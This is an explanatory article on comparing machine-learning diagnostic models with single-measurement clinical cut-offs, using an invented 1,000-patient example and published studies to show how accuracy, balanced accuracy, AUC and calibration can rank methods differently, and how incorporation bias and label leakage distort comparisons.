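# Comparing machine-learning diagnostic models with a simple clinical threshold rule: when accuracy, AUC and Brier score disagree

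## A cut-off on one measurement and a learned classifier

Many diagnoses rely on a *threshold rule*, which classes a patient as positive when one measurement passes a fixed value, the *cut-off*. For example, glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c), the share of haemoglobin that carries sugar, points to diabetes at 6.5% or more. A doctor who suspects tuberculosis in the fluid around a lung may measure the enzyme adenosine deaminase in that fluid and compare the result with a cut-off.

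Researchers now offer learned classifiers as replacements for such rules. A *learned classifier*, or model, is a program fitted to past patients whose diagnoses are already known. It uses information from a new patient's records, such as age, symptoms and blood tests, to produce a score, often meant as a probability of disease. One can compare the two methods by applying both to the same patients and counting the mistakes, but the result depends on how one counts, which patients one tests, and how strictly one separates the patients used to build the model from those used to test it.

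### Labels, scores and probabilities

Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, distinguish diagnostic tests with dichotomous results (whether the patient can fully straighten an injured elbow), results on a few ordered levels, and continuous results, such as the blood level of B-type natriuretic peptide, a marker of heart failure that runs from 0 to above 1,300 picograms per millilitre. A threshold rule turns a continuous result into a dichotomous one. Under the HbA1c rule, patients at 6.4% and 6.5% get opposite answers, while patients at 6.5% and 12% get the same one.

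Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, explain how a classifier learns, using records of 270 patients that list 13 features (age, type of chest pain and so on) and whether each patient had heart disease. To build a decision tree, the algorithm tries every possible split point on every feature and keeps the split whose two resulting groups give predictions closest to the known diagnoses. It then repeats the search inside each group. A new patient follows the splits down to a final group, and the tree returns either the most common diagnosis in that group or the proportion of its members who had the disease. Stronger methods combine many trees. A random forest averages trees grown on random samples of the patients, and boosting adds trees one after another, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A tree with a single split on a continuous feature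 is a threshold rule whose cut-off came from the data.

The output can therefore be a label, a score or a probability. A *label* is a yes or a no. A *score* is a number that ranks patients, with higher values for those more likely to be ill, but its size need not mean anything else. A *probability* should also match how often the disease occurs, so that about 20% of patients given a risk of 20% have it. When this holds across the range of predictions, the model has good *calibration*. Anyone can turn a score or a probability into a label by choosing a cut-off at or above which to act, but the label can't be turned back because it doesn't record how far the patient's value was from the cut-off.

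A model's output can lie between 0 and 1 without being an accurate probability. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients with known risks and compared those risks with the predictions of several models. One was TabICLv2, a neural network pretrained on artificial data tables. Given 3,000 past patients, 3% of whom had the event, it predicted an average risk of only about 2.3% to 2.4%. Part of its miscalibration came from a constant by which the software divides the network's raw outputs before converting them to probabilities. In simulations with a 10% event rate and 3,000 past patients, changing that constant from 0.9 to 1.0 removed about half of the average gap between predicted and true risk. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the order of the raw outputs, so checking only how the model ranks patients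 would not detect this kind of error.

### The reference standard and the four counts

Scoring either method requires knowing who is really ill. The *reference standard* (Kohn and many others write "gold standard") is the best available test or judgement for deciding this, such as an X-ray for a broken elbow, a bacterial culture for whooping cough, or the agreed opinion of two cardiologists for acute heart failure. Every patient in a study needs it. *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that estimates can be biased when researchers analyse only the patients who received it, whether they are testing a laboratory marker or a model. Kohn and colleagues give an extreme case. In a study of 1,366 children, pain in the lower right abdomen was present in 96% of those with appendicitis and 95% of those without, which makes the sign look worthless.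 But the reference standard was what the surgeon found on removing the appendix, so the study included only children who had surgery, and children without the pain rarely had it.

The rest of the comparison uses an invented example of 1,000 patients. According to the reference standard, 200 of them have the disease, so the *prevalence*, the share of tested patients with the disease, is 20%. Each patient has one continuous measurement, grouped here into four bands around the cut-off.

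| Measurement | Diseased | Healthy | Share diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above the cut-off | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| Just above | 45 | 35 | 56% |
| Just below | 36 | 84 | 30% |
| Well below | 24 | 676 | 3.4% |

The threshold rule classifies the top two bands as positive. Comparing its results with the reference standard gives four counts, which make up a table called the *confusion matrix*.

| | Diseased | Healthy |
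|---|---|---|
| Rule positive | 140 true positives (TP) | 40 false positives (FP) |
| Rule negative | 60 false negatives (FN) | 760 true negatives (TN) |

Four rates follow from these counts. Two of them start from what the patient has, and two from what the test shows.

| Rate | Formula | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of diseased patients who test positive | TP / (TP + FN) | 140/200 = 70% |
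| Specificity: share of healthy patients who test negative | TN / (TN + FP) | 760/800 = 95% |
| Positive predictive value: share of positives who are diseased | TP / (TP + FP) | 140/180 = 78% |
| Negative predictive value: share of negatives who are healthy | TN / (TN + FN) | 760/820 = 93% |

A patient with a positive result wants to know the positive predictive value, which depends on the prevalence. Kohn and colleagues illustrate how misleading it can be with a study of spinal epidural abscess, a collection of pus beside the spinal cord. The researchers compared 63 patients who had an abscess with 126 controls. Five of the patients with an abscess and one control had the classic combination of fever, back pain and neurological signs, so the researchers reported a positive predictive value of 5/6, or 83%. That figure holds only where a third of such patients have an abscess, a share the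 researchers set by choosing two controls for each patient with an abscess. If the true share were 1 in 100, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a predictive value of about 9%.

In the invented data, the yes-or-no answer also hides the fact that a value just below the cut-off raises the probability of disease from 20% to 30%, even though the rule returns a negative. A *likelihood ratio* is the frequency of a result among diseased patients divided by its frequency among healthy ones, and a ratio above 1 makes disease more likely. Values just below the cut-off occur in 18% of diseased patients and 10.5% of healthy ones, a ratio of 1.7. The two middle bands, which make up the borderline range, hold 200 of the 1,000 patients and 71 of the rule's 100 mistakes.

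The model in the example uses other information about the same patients, not this measurement. To keep the arithmetic short, it gives only four different probabilities.

| Predicted probability | Diseased | Healthy | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| 0.45 | 54 | 66 | 120 |
| 0.15 | 39 | 221 | 260 |
| 0.022 | 11 | 489 | 500 |

The model's predicted probabilities are perfectly calibrated by construction. Of the 120 patients at 0.80, 96 have the disease, as do 54 of the 120 at 0.45, and the lower probabilities match in the same way. A confusion matrix also requires a *probability threshold*, the predicted probability at or above which one would act. A threshold of 0.80 flags 120 patients and a threshold of 0.45 flags 240, so the same model can produce quite different counts of false positives and false negatives.

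### When the measurement helps to define the disease

All of these rates assume that the reference standard is independent of the method under test. *Incorporation bias* arises when the result under test is used to decide who is ill. One study assessed how well troponin T, a blood marker of heart damage, predicted major cardiac events, but defined one of those events, a heart attack, by a raised troponin T. Kohn and colleagues use this study to show that incorporation bias makes both sensitivity and specificity too high. In an example from Catalog of Bias, an online reference work, researchers counted prostate-specific antigen among the criteria for prostate cancer and so overstated the sensitivity of the antigen test.

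Circularity can also arise through a person's judgment. *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (2008) discusses research on scans for faulty shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeon's decision to operate, and the surgeons had almost certainly used the scans to decide.

When a threshold rule is compared with a model, this bias can favour only one of them. Suppose the doctors who settled the diagnoses in the invented example had seen the measurement and let it influence them in doubtful cases, so that they labelled 10 of the 35 healthy patients just above the cut-off as diseased and 10 of the 36 diseased patients just below it as healthy. The rule's sensitivity would rise from 70% to 75% and its specificity from 95% to 96%, although the rule had not changed. The model, which does not receive the measurement, would not benefit,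 and on average the new labels would lower its measured performance.

When the model does receive the measurement that defines the label, the comparison favours the model. In *Label leakage unmasked*, Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026) examined public autism-screening data on 1,054 toddlers, who are labelled as having "autism traits" exactly when they score above 3 on a ten-question checklist. They pooled the toddlers with 6,075 older people, whose labels also depend heavily on a questionnaire score, and compared models by AUC. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models that received the questionnaire score reached 1.000, and the best model with neither the score nor the questions reached 0.766. The models with a perfect AUC had recovered the scoring rule,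 which is no evidence that they could detect autism.

*Predicting Hungry Bone Syndrome with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Baloi, Sandesc and colleagues, 2026) studied 90 dialysis patients who had parathyroid surgery, and tried to predict which of them would have a long, dangerous fall in blood calcium afterwards. Alkaline phosphatase, measured in blood before the operation, had an AUC of 0.958 on its own, higher than any of the eight learned models that combined it with other features (the best reached 0.941). All 26 patients with a value above 300 units per litre developed the syndrome. But raised alkaline phosphatase was among the findings that could support the diagnosis, a partial overlap between predictor and outcome that is harder to notice than a complete one. When the definition used calcium alone, the count fell to 24 of 26. Alkaline phosphatase remains a strong predictor, but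 with 90 patients, the gap between 0.958 and 0.941 is weak evidence that it outperforms the learned models.

### Why a simple rule is a serious competitor

A threshold rule requires only one test. Anyone can check its result against the laboratory report, and there is nothing to refit, although a laboratory that switches to a different assay may have to change the cut-off. Models need more maintenance. On four real clinical data sets, Ebrahim found that no model stayed calibrated when the event rate differed between populations, and that recalibrating on 500 local patients largely restored calibration. The threshold rule gives no probabilities to recalibrate, but its predictive values also change with prevalence.

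Machine-learning research provided early evidence that simple rules also do well on accuracy. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, wrote a program called 1R, which builds one rule from each feature and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the training data, and compared it with C4, then a leading decision-tree program. Holte split each of 16 datasets at random into two thirds for training and one third for testing, repeated this 25 times and averaged the share of correct answers. 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4 on average, but much of that gap came from two datasets, including a chess problem on which 1R scored 67.6% and C4 99.2%. On the other 14 datasets, the average gap was 3.1 points. On the heart-disease data, 1R scored 73.4% and C4 73.6%.

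On the thyroid data, 1R was correct 97.2% of the time, but always giving the more common answer would have been correct 95.2% of the time. On the breast-cancer data, 1R was correct 68.7% of the time, less than the 70.3% from always giving the more common answer. Holte's rules could also split a measurement into several intervals, so some were more flexible than a clinical cut-off, and he measured only accuracy.

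Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, moved up one step in complexity, to short checklists that are "fast, frugal, and clear". Their procedure selects a few features, fits a regression to them and rounds the weights to small whole numbers, so that a person can add up the points mentally. Across 22 public datasets, checklists with at most five features had a mean AUC of 87%, about the same as logistic regression on all the features, against 92% for random forests. They also offered an explanation. Suppose that a full model's scores follow a normal distribution with the same variance in the diseased and the healthy, and that simplifying the model amounts to adding random noise to those scores. Then

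$$\text{AUC}_{\text{simple}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_{\text{full}})}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within each group. With γ = 0.5, a full AUC of 0.92 falls only to 0.87. Noise as large as the spread of the scores themselves (γ = 1) still leaves 0.84. Simplification can be quite crude before the ranking suffers much, provided its errors behave like random noise.

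Building such rules is now partly automatic. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model to propose candidate rules with round thresholds, such as a heart rate of at least 100, and then to check whether each makes clinical sense.

More recent results favour the models. Meirman, Rokach and colleagues (2026), in *COMBIO*, compared XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, with the best single laboratory value on six prediction tasks. XGBoost had the higher AUC in five, for example 0.848 against 0.737 for death in hospital. The exception was a liver-disease dataset with 175 test patients, where XGBoost scored 0.698 and the best single value 0.735. The researchers picked the best single value after seeing the test results, which favoured the single values. But they also excluded any measurement that defined the outcome, to avoid circularity,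 and this favoured XGBoost. The diabetes task left out HbA1c for this reason, and glucose was left out as well. The best remaining value was C-reactive protein, a general marker of inflammation that doctors don't use to diagnose diabetes. XGBoost beat it by 0.853 to 0.725, but this doesn't show how a model would compare with a cut-off doctors actually use.

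## Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity at one operating point

*Accuracy* is the share of patients whom a method classifies correctly. The threshold rule in the invented example correctly classifies 140 diseased and 760 healthy patients, so its accuracy is 0.900. The learned model's accuracy depends on its probability threshold. The model flags 120 patients at a threshold of 0.5 and 240 at 0.3 or any other value between 0.15 and 0.45. These two choices give the model different *operating points*. An operating point is the sensitivity and specificity that a method has at one cut-off or threshold.

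| Method | Cases found (of 200) | False alarms (of 800) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 140 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.900 |
| Model, threshold 0.5 | 96 | 24 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.872 |
| Model, threshold 0.3 | 150 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.8875 | 0.860 |
| Calling everyone healthy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.800 |

The rule is the most accurate of the four. But at a threshold of 0.3 the model finds 10 more cases than the rule, and at 0.5 it raises 16 fewer false alarms.

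### How prevalence enters accuracy

A method's true positives are its sensitivity times the number of diseased patients, and its true negatives are its specificity times the number of healthy ones. Adding the two and dividing by the number of patients gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times \text{specificity}$$

where π is the prevalence. For the rule, this is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.900. Because the healthy outnumber the diseased by four to one, a point of specificity is worth four times as much as a point of sensitivity. Put another way, every wrong answer counts once, whether it is a missed case or a false alarm. Moving from the rule to the model at 0.3 trades 10 fewer missed cases for 50 more false alarms, which makes 40 more errors and costs four points of accuracy. Many doctors would accept that trade for a dangerous disease that is easy to treat.

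The accuracy ranking can also change with prevalence, even if each method's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Above a prevalence of about 56%, the model at 0.3 would be more accurate than the rule. Below about 8%, the model at 0.5 would be more accurate than the rule, and below about 6%, calling everyone healthy would be more accurate than any of the methods. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, worked through a similar case with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. As the prevalence fell from 50% to 0.1%, accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90, while the positive predictive value fell from 0.889 to 0.008.

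The formula is also a quick check on published comparisons. Accuracy must lie between sensitivity and specificity, and any two different values of sensitivity and specificity, together with the accuracy, fix the prevalence:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{specificity}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{specificity}}$$

If the result is far from the study's reported prevalence, the three figures probably don't come from the same patients at the same threshold. Baygin and colleagues caution that this alone doesn't prove a mistake in the experiment, since researchers sometimes average each figure separately over several test sets.

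### When calling everyone healthy is the most accurate answer

A study from Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, presented by Se-eun Koo and Soo-Youn Lee in July 2026, shows how badly accuracy can mislead when a disease is rare. It concerns phaeochromocytoma and paraganglioma, tumours in or near the adrenal glands that overproduce stress hormones. The recommended first test measures metanephrines, the breakdown products of those hormones, in blood. *Large-scale study points to potential — and challenges — of using machine learning* (2026), a press release from the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM), reports that 19,797 of the 20,516 adults tested did not have a tumour, which leaves 719 (3.5%) who did.

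Calling all 20,516 people healthy would therefore be about 96.5% accurate, but it would miss every tumour. Of the people without a tumour, 25.2%, or about 4,990, had raised metanephrines. Even if everyone with a tumour also had a raised result, flagging all raised results would be only about 75.7% accurate. That rule would still be more useful, because a normal result would make a tumour very unlikely and a raised one would increase its probability from 3.5% to about 12.6%, enough to justify another test in many patients.

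To reduce the false positives, Koo and Lee gave machine-learning models the metanephrine results together with kidney and urine tests, medications and other diagnoses. The best model raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.91, and The Pathologist's *ADLM 2026* (2026) attributes most of the gain to the clinical and medication data. A laboratory can't tell from a higher AUC how many of the 4,990 false positives would disappear at a threshold where the model still finds the tumours.

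After submitting their results, the researchers were testing a prototype app when they began to suspect that the model was using signs of doctors' own suspicions. Doctors order certain follow-up tests when they already think a patient may have a tumour, so the presence of a result in the record is itself a clue. Further analyses showed that this "informative missingness" explained much of the improvement. A model that depends on it could do poorly where doctors order tests differently, or when a laboratory applies it before anyone has ordered the follow-up tests. ADLM reports that the two researchers have since rebuilt their approach with a new algorithm.

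*Utility of disease probability scores to guide decision-making during screening* covers other models for the same tumours that rely on a short, fixed list of inputs: age, the patient's risk before the test, metanephrines and methoxytyramine, a related breakdown product. The researchers trained the models on 2,046 patients and tested them on another 1,641, and the five best had AUCs of 0.988 to 0.994 in the second group. These figures can't be compared directly with 0.91 because the patients were different from those in Seoul, but they make it likely that models can add something to this test.

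### Why a threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary

Software commonly classifies a patient as ill when the predicted probability reaches 0.5. If the probabilities are well calibrated, this threshold gives the highest accuracy, because a patient above it is more likely to be ill than healthy. But accuracy is a good basis for choosing 0.5 only if a missed case and a false alarm do equal harm.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, set out the general rule, which they trace to medical papers of the 1970s. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, *H* the harm of treating one who doesn't, and *p* the probability of disease. On average, treatment gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*H*, so it is worthwhile when *p* exceeds

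$$p^{*} = \frac{H}{H+B}$$

The threshold *p*\* equals 0.5 only when the harm *H* and the benefit *B* are equal. An American guideline recommends considering preventive drugs when a woman's predicted risk of invasive breast cancer within five years is above 1.66%. If we read that figure as *p*\*, the benefit of the drugs to a woman who would develop cancer is worth about 59 times the harm to one who wouldn't.

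The right threshold also varies between people who use the same model. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that a threshold of 10% is often recommended for ADNEX, and that clinicians from different countries suggested values from 5% to 40%, all below 50%. The essay *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix* (2018) argues against fixed labels because people with different values need different risk thresholds, and whoever builds the model doesn't know those values.

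At a threshold other than 50%, a model's accuracy can fall when its predictions improve. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold it correctly flagged 414 of the cancers and wrongly flagged 164 of the 460 benign tumours, an accuracy of 0.79. It also underestimated the risk, with 23% more cancers than predicted. When they corrected the probabilities, more women moved above 10%, so sensitivity rose while specificity and accuracy fell. A woman with a 12% risk should be flagged under the surgeons' 10% threshold, but she probably has a benign tumour, so flagging her usually counts as an error.

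### Balanced accuracy and the Youden index

One common remedy for the effect of prevalence is *balanced accuracy*, the plain average of sensitivity and specificity. The *Youden index*, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950, contains the same information on another scale:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2} \qquad J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

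A rule that calls everyone healthy has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a Youden index of 0, whatever the prevalence. In a constructed example with 100 positive cases among 10,000, Baygin and colleagues compared this rule with a screening model that found 80 of the cases and raised 495 false alarms. The rule had higher accuracy (0.990 versus 0.949), but the screening model had higher balanced accuracy (0.875 versus 0.500).

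In the invented example, the rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.825, compared with 0.819 for the model at a threshold of 0.3 and 0.725 at a threshold of 0.5. The rule is still slightly ahead, but the order of the model's two thresholds has reversed.

Balanced accuracy weights the two kinds of error differently from accuracy. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes it as accuracy on a balanced data set, one in which half the patients are diseased. With 200 diseased and 800 healthy patients, one missed case lowers sensitivity by 1/200 and one false alarm lowers specificity by 1/800, so a missed case counts as much as four false alarms. The model at 0.3 finds 10 more cases than the rule but raises five more false alarms for each. The rule therefore scores higher on both metrics, since the model would need fewer than one false alarm per additional case to win on accuracy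 and fewer than four to win on balanced accuracy. A doctor willing to accept six false alarms per additional case would still prefer the model.

The number four comes from the mix of patients in the study, not from a doctor's judgement. If the prevalence were 1%, a missed case would count as much as 99 false alarms. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, objects to using the index to set cut-offs for this reason, and doubts that the implied ratio matches what decision makers want. *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* describes the index as a summary for cases in which false positives and false negatives matter about equally. If that means one false positive matters as much as one false negative, it holds only where half the patients have the disease. Ordinary accuracy gives the two errors equal weight at any prevalence.

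For a calibrated model, the threshold that maximises the Youden index is close to the prevalence, which can be far from 0.5. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) compared several thresholds for predicting death in hospital, which was uncommon. The conventional 0.5 generally gave the lowest sensitivity and balanced accuracy because it flagged few of the patients who died. The Youden thresholds were reasonably close to the death rate in each diagnostic group. They consistently gave the highest balanced accuracy, because maximising the Youden index also maximises balanced accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues reject this way of choosing a threshold for medical use. They argue that the choice should depend on the consequences of treating and not treating, which sensitivity and specificity don't account for.

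### Matching one rate to compare the other

The rule has higher specificity and the model at 0.3 has higher sensitivity, so these two operating points alone don't show which method separates patients better. Combining sensitivity and specificity into a single number involves a judgment about how much each type of error matters. To avoid this, one can adjust the model's threshold until its sensitivity equals the rule's and then compare specificity, or match specificity and compare sensitivity.

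The invented model gives only four different probabilities, so no threshold gives it exactly the rule's sensitivity of 0.70. To match it, the model must flag everyone with a predicted probability of 0.80 and a random 81% of those at 0.45. (Most real models give many more distinct values, so moving the threshold is enough.) The model then finds 140 cases, as the rule does, but raises about 78 false alarms against the rule's 40. At the rule's specificity of 0.95, both raise 40 false alarms, but the model finds about 109 cases and the rule 140. The rule is better at this operating point, by a margin that neither accuracy nor balanced accuracy makes obvious.

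This result doesn't carry over to other operating points. Someone who wants to find at least 90% of cases can lower the model's threshold to 0.15, which finds 189 of the 200 but produces 311 false alarms. The rule can't do this without a new cut-off. Matching also doesn't show that the existing sensitivity is the right one. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a requirement such as "at least 90% sensitivity" can correspond to very different probability thresholds, depending on specificity and prevalence.

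In *TRACE*, a study of heart attacks, Panchumarthi, Lu and colleagues (2026) used matching in both directions. They trained a model on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, paired with cardiologists' reports. They then tested how well it detects a sudden blockage of a coronary artery. Guideline criteria are based on a change in the recording called ST elevation, and they miss an estimated 25% to 34% of blockages.

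The test used 5,813 recordings that ambulance crews in one county made over six years from patients with suspected acute coronary disease. Cardiologists reviewed each patient's angiograms, blood tests and later course to decide who had had a blockage. The comparator was the treating team's decision whether to call in the catheterisation laboratory. Those decisions had a sensitivity of 0.781 and a false positive rate (1 minus specificity) of 0.503.

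| | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treating teams' decisions | 0.781 | 0.503 |
| TRACE, matched on sensitivity | 0.781 | 0.188 |
| TRACE, matched on false positive rate | 0.929 | 0.503 |

At equal sensitivity, TRACE had 62.6% fewer false positives. At an equal false positive rate, its sensitivity was 14.8 points higher, a relative gain of 19%. Panchumarthi and colleagues translate these gains into 90 more blockages found over the six years, or up to 1,639 unnecessary referrals identified. A hospital couldn't have both gains in full because they require different thresholds, but a threshold between the two would give some of each. Patients whose blockage the teams missed waited 20.8 hours on average for catheterisation, compared with 0.81 hours for those whose blockage the teams recognised.

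The same counts imply that about one recording in ten came from a patient with a blockage. Calling no one in would therefore have been the most accurate of the three options, at about 90%, compared with about 53% for the teams' decisions and about 81% for TRACE at the same sensitivity as the teams.

This is strong evidence that TRACE ranks these patients better than the teams' decisions did, but weaker evidence about how it would perform in future use. All the recordings came from one county, and the researchers trained and tested the final classifier on different parts of the same collection. The teams' decisions also reflected both the ST-elevation criteria and the judgement of doctors applying them under pressure, so the study doesn't show how TRACE would compare with the written criteria followed exactly.

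Both matched points lie on TRACE's ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate over all thresholds. A hospital has to fix its threshold before it knows the outcomes, and may then miss the intended sensitivity. Baygin and colleagues show the safer procedure on constructed data with a prevalence of 10%. They chose a threshold that gave a sensitivity of at least 0.95 on 2,000 cases and applied it unchanged to 2,000 others, where sensitivity was 0.950 and specificity 0.807. A threshold of 0.5 on the same scores gave a sensitivity of 0.820 and a specificity of 0.940. By the accuracy formula, accuracy is about 82% at the chosen threshold and about 93% at 0.5.

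### An older case where accuracy and AUC disagree

Published tables often report accuracy at the default threshold beside AUC, and the two can rank models differently. One example is *Building Computational Models to Predict One-Year Mortality in ICU Patients* (Barrett, Payrovnaziri and colleagues, 2018). Its models predicted death within a year of a hospital admission for a heart attack or its after-effects, which is a future event and not a diagnosis. Of the 5,436 admissions, 1,629 were followed by death within a year, so predicting survival for everyone would be 70% accurate.

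They compared nearly twenty methods, including OneR, a version of Holte's one-feature program, and a random forest.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneR (one variable) | 84.88% | 0.749 | 0.499 | 0.993 |
| Random forest | 84.60% | 0.893 | 0.514 | 0.949 |
| Bayes net | 81.55% | 0.889 | 0.744 | 0.674 |

OneR classified about 15 more of the 5,436 admissions correctly than the random forest did. The forest identified roughly 24 more deaths but raised roughly 39 more false alarms. Both missed about half of the deaths. The Bayes net, which combines the variables through a network of conditional probabilities, was less accurate than either but identified about 400 more deaths than OneR.

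The table doesn't name OneR's variable, but it was probably discharge location. OneR's accuracy, sensitivity and predictive value are identical to those of a decision tree that Barrett and colleagues built from admission data alone, which included discharge location. In this database, the discharge location can record that the patient died in hospital, which would explain why almost everyone whom OneR flagged had died. If so, part of OneR's accuracy came from using the outcome itself as a predictor, and the rule would be no use to a doctor deciding how to treat a patient on arrival.

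OneR sorts patients into two groups and can't distinguish between those within a group, so it can't separate about half of the people who died from nearly all the survivors. The random forest gives these patients different scores. Its AUC of 0.893 means that it usually scored patients who died higher than those who survived, including many whom it missed at the default threshold.

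## AUC when one method gives only yes or no

Many comparisons between a model and a clinical cut-off report pairs of AUCs such as 0.893 for the random forest and 0.749 for OneR. The forest's AUC summarises a whole curve, while OneR's summarises a single point.

### Drawing the curve

The *ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve* shows every operating point a method offers. In the invented example, when the threshold is so high that the model flags nobody, it finds no cases and raises no false alarms, which puts it in the bottom left corner of the plot. At a threshold of 0.80 the model flags its top group, and each lower threshold adds another group until the model flags everyone.

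| Flag patients at or above | Cases found (of 200) | False alarms (of 800) | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nobody) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 96 | 24 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| 0.45 | 150 | 90 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| 0.15 | 189 | 311 | 0.39 | 0.945 |
| 0.022 | 200 | 800 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, with straight lines joining the points. Random guessing gives the diagonal, and a perfect method gives a curve that runs up the left edge and then along the top. The slope of each segment is the likelihood ratio of the group of patients it adds. This ratio is 0.48/0.03 = 16 for patients with a predicted risk of 0.80 and 0.09 for those with a predicted risk of 0.022, so the curve rises steeply and then flattens.

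### Counting pairs

One can also calculate the AUC without a plot by pairing each of the 200 diseased patients with each of the 800 healthy ones, which makes 160,000 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the diseased patient has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Van Calster and colleagues point out that this equals the statistic of the Mann–Whitney test, a rank test for comparing two groups, divided by the number of pairs.

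| Probability given to the diseased patient | Diseased patients | Healthy patients with a lower probability | Healthy patients with the same probability | Pairs won, ties counting half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 96 | 776 | 24 | 75,648 |
| 0.45 | 54 | 710 | 66 | 40,122 |
| 0.15 | 39 | 489 | 221 | 23,380.5 |
| 0.022 | 11 | 0 | 489 | 2,689.5 |

In the first row, each of the 96 patients scores higher than 776 healthy ones and ties with 24, so the row contributes 96 × (776 + 12) = 75,648. The total for all rows is 141,840, and dividing by 160,000 gives an AUC of 0.887. This is how often the model could pick out the ill patient from a pair known to contain exactly one, a task doctors don't face. It doesn't mean that the model is right about 88.7% of patients.

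### One point and two straight lines

The threshold rule gives only two values, so its plot has one point between the corners, at a false positive rate of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 0.70. The pair count is short. The rule ranks a pair correctly when the diseased patient is positive and the healthy one negative, which happens in 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% of pairs. It ties when both are positive (3.5%) or both negative (28.5%). Half of those ties, 16%, brings the AUC to 0.825. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, derives the general formula, with *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity:

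$$\text{AUC} = Se \cdot Sp + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[Se(1-Sp) + (1-Se)Sp\big] = \frac{Se+Sp}{2}$$

The AUC of a yes-or-no rule equals its balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity. OneR has a sensitivity of 0.499 and a specificity of about 0.998, so its AUC is 0.749.

The laboratory measurement has a higher AUC than the yes-or-no rule based on it. Ranking the 1,000 patients by their four bands, from well above the cut-off to well below it, and counting pairs in the same way gives an AUC of 0.904. The patients and the test are the same, but the rule treats a value just above the cut-off as equal to one well above it, and such ties lower its AUC by eight points.

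The winner therefore depends on how the rule and the model enter the comparison.

| What enters the comparison | Rule or its measurement | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Both as yes or no (model at a threshold of 0.3) | 0.825 | 0.819 |
| Both as scores | 0.904 | 0.887 |
| Rule as yes or no, model as a score | 0.825 | 0.887 |

Only the mixed comparison in the last row puts the model ahead. It isn't always unfair. If the laboratory reports just "positive" or "negative", the doctor really does have less to go on than the model's user. But if the report prints the number, as most do, the measurement is the proper opponent for a model's score. Muschelli suggests another repair, which is to dichotomise the continuous predictor at its best threshold and compare sensitivity and specificity. (Whether a gap as small as 0.904 against 0.887 is more than chance is a matter for DeLong's test, the usual method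 for comparing two AUCs on the same patients.)

The loss also appears in real data. Mbizvo and Larner (2021), in *ROC plot and AUC with binary classifiers*, analysed 755 patients at a cognitive clinic in Liverpool who had taken a short test scored from 0 to 30, on which low scores suggest dementia. The AUC was 0.886 for the full score and 0.809 when the score was reduced to yes or no at a cutoff of 20. The drop was smaller for Codex, a decision tree that sorts patients into four levels of dementia risk and so has less detail to lose than a test with 31 possible scores. Merging the four levels into two lowered its AUC from 0.856 to 0.836.

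Mbizvo and Larner also tried a formula that works in the opposite direction. It takes the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR), which is the odds of a positive result among the diseased divided by the odds among the healthy, and assumes that this ratio stays the same at every cut-off. A single operating point is then enough to infer a complete smooth curve:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{DOR}}{(\text{DOR}-1)^2}\big[(\text{DOR}-1) - \ln \text{DOR}\big]$$

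For one simple sign, whether the patient came to the clinic with a companion, the formula based on the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) gave an AUC of 0.879, while the pair count gave 0.748. The invented rule has a DOR of 44, so the formula gives it an AUC of 0.934, which is higher than the AUC of the underlying measurement. When a yes-or-no sign has no underlying measurement, the inferred curve describes cut-offs that don't exist.

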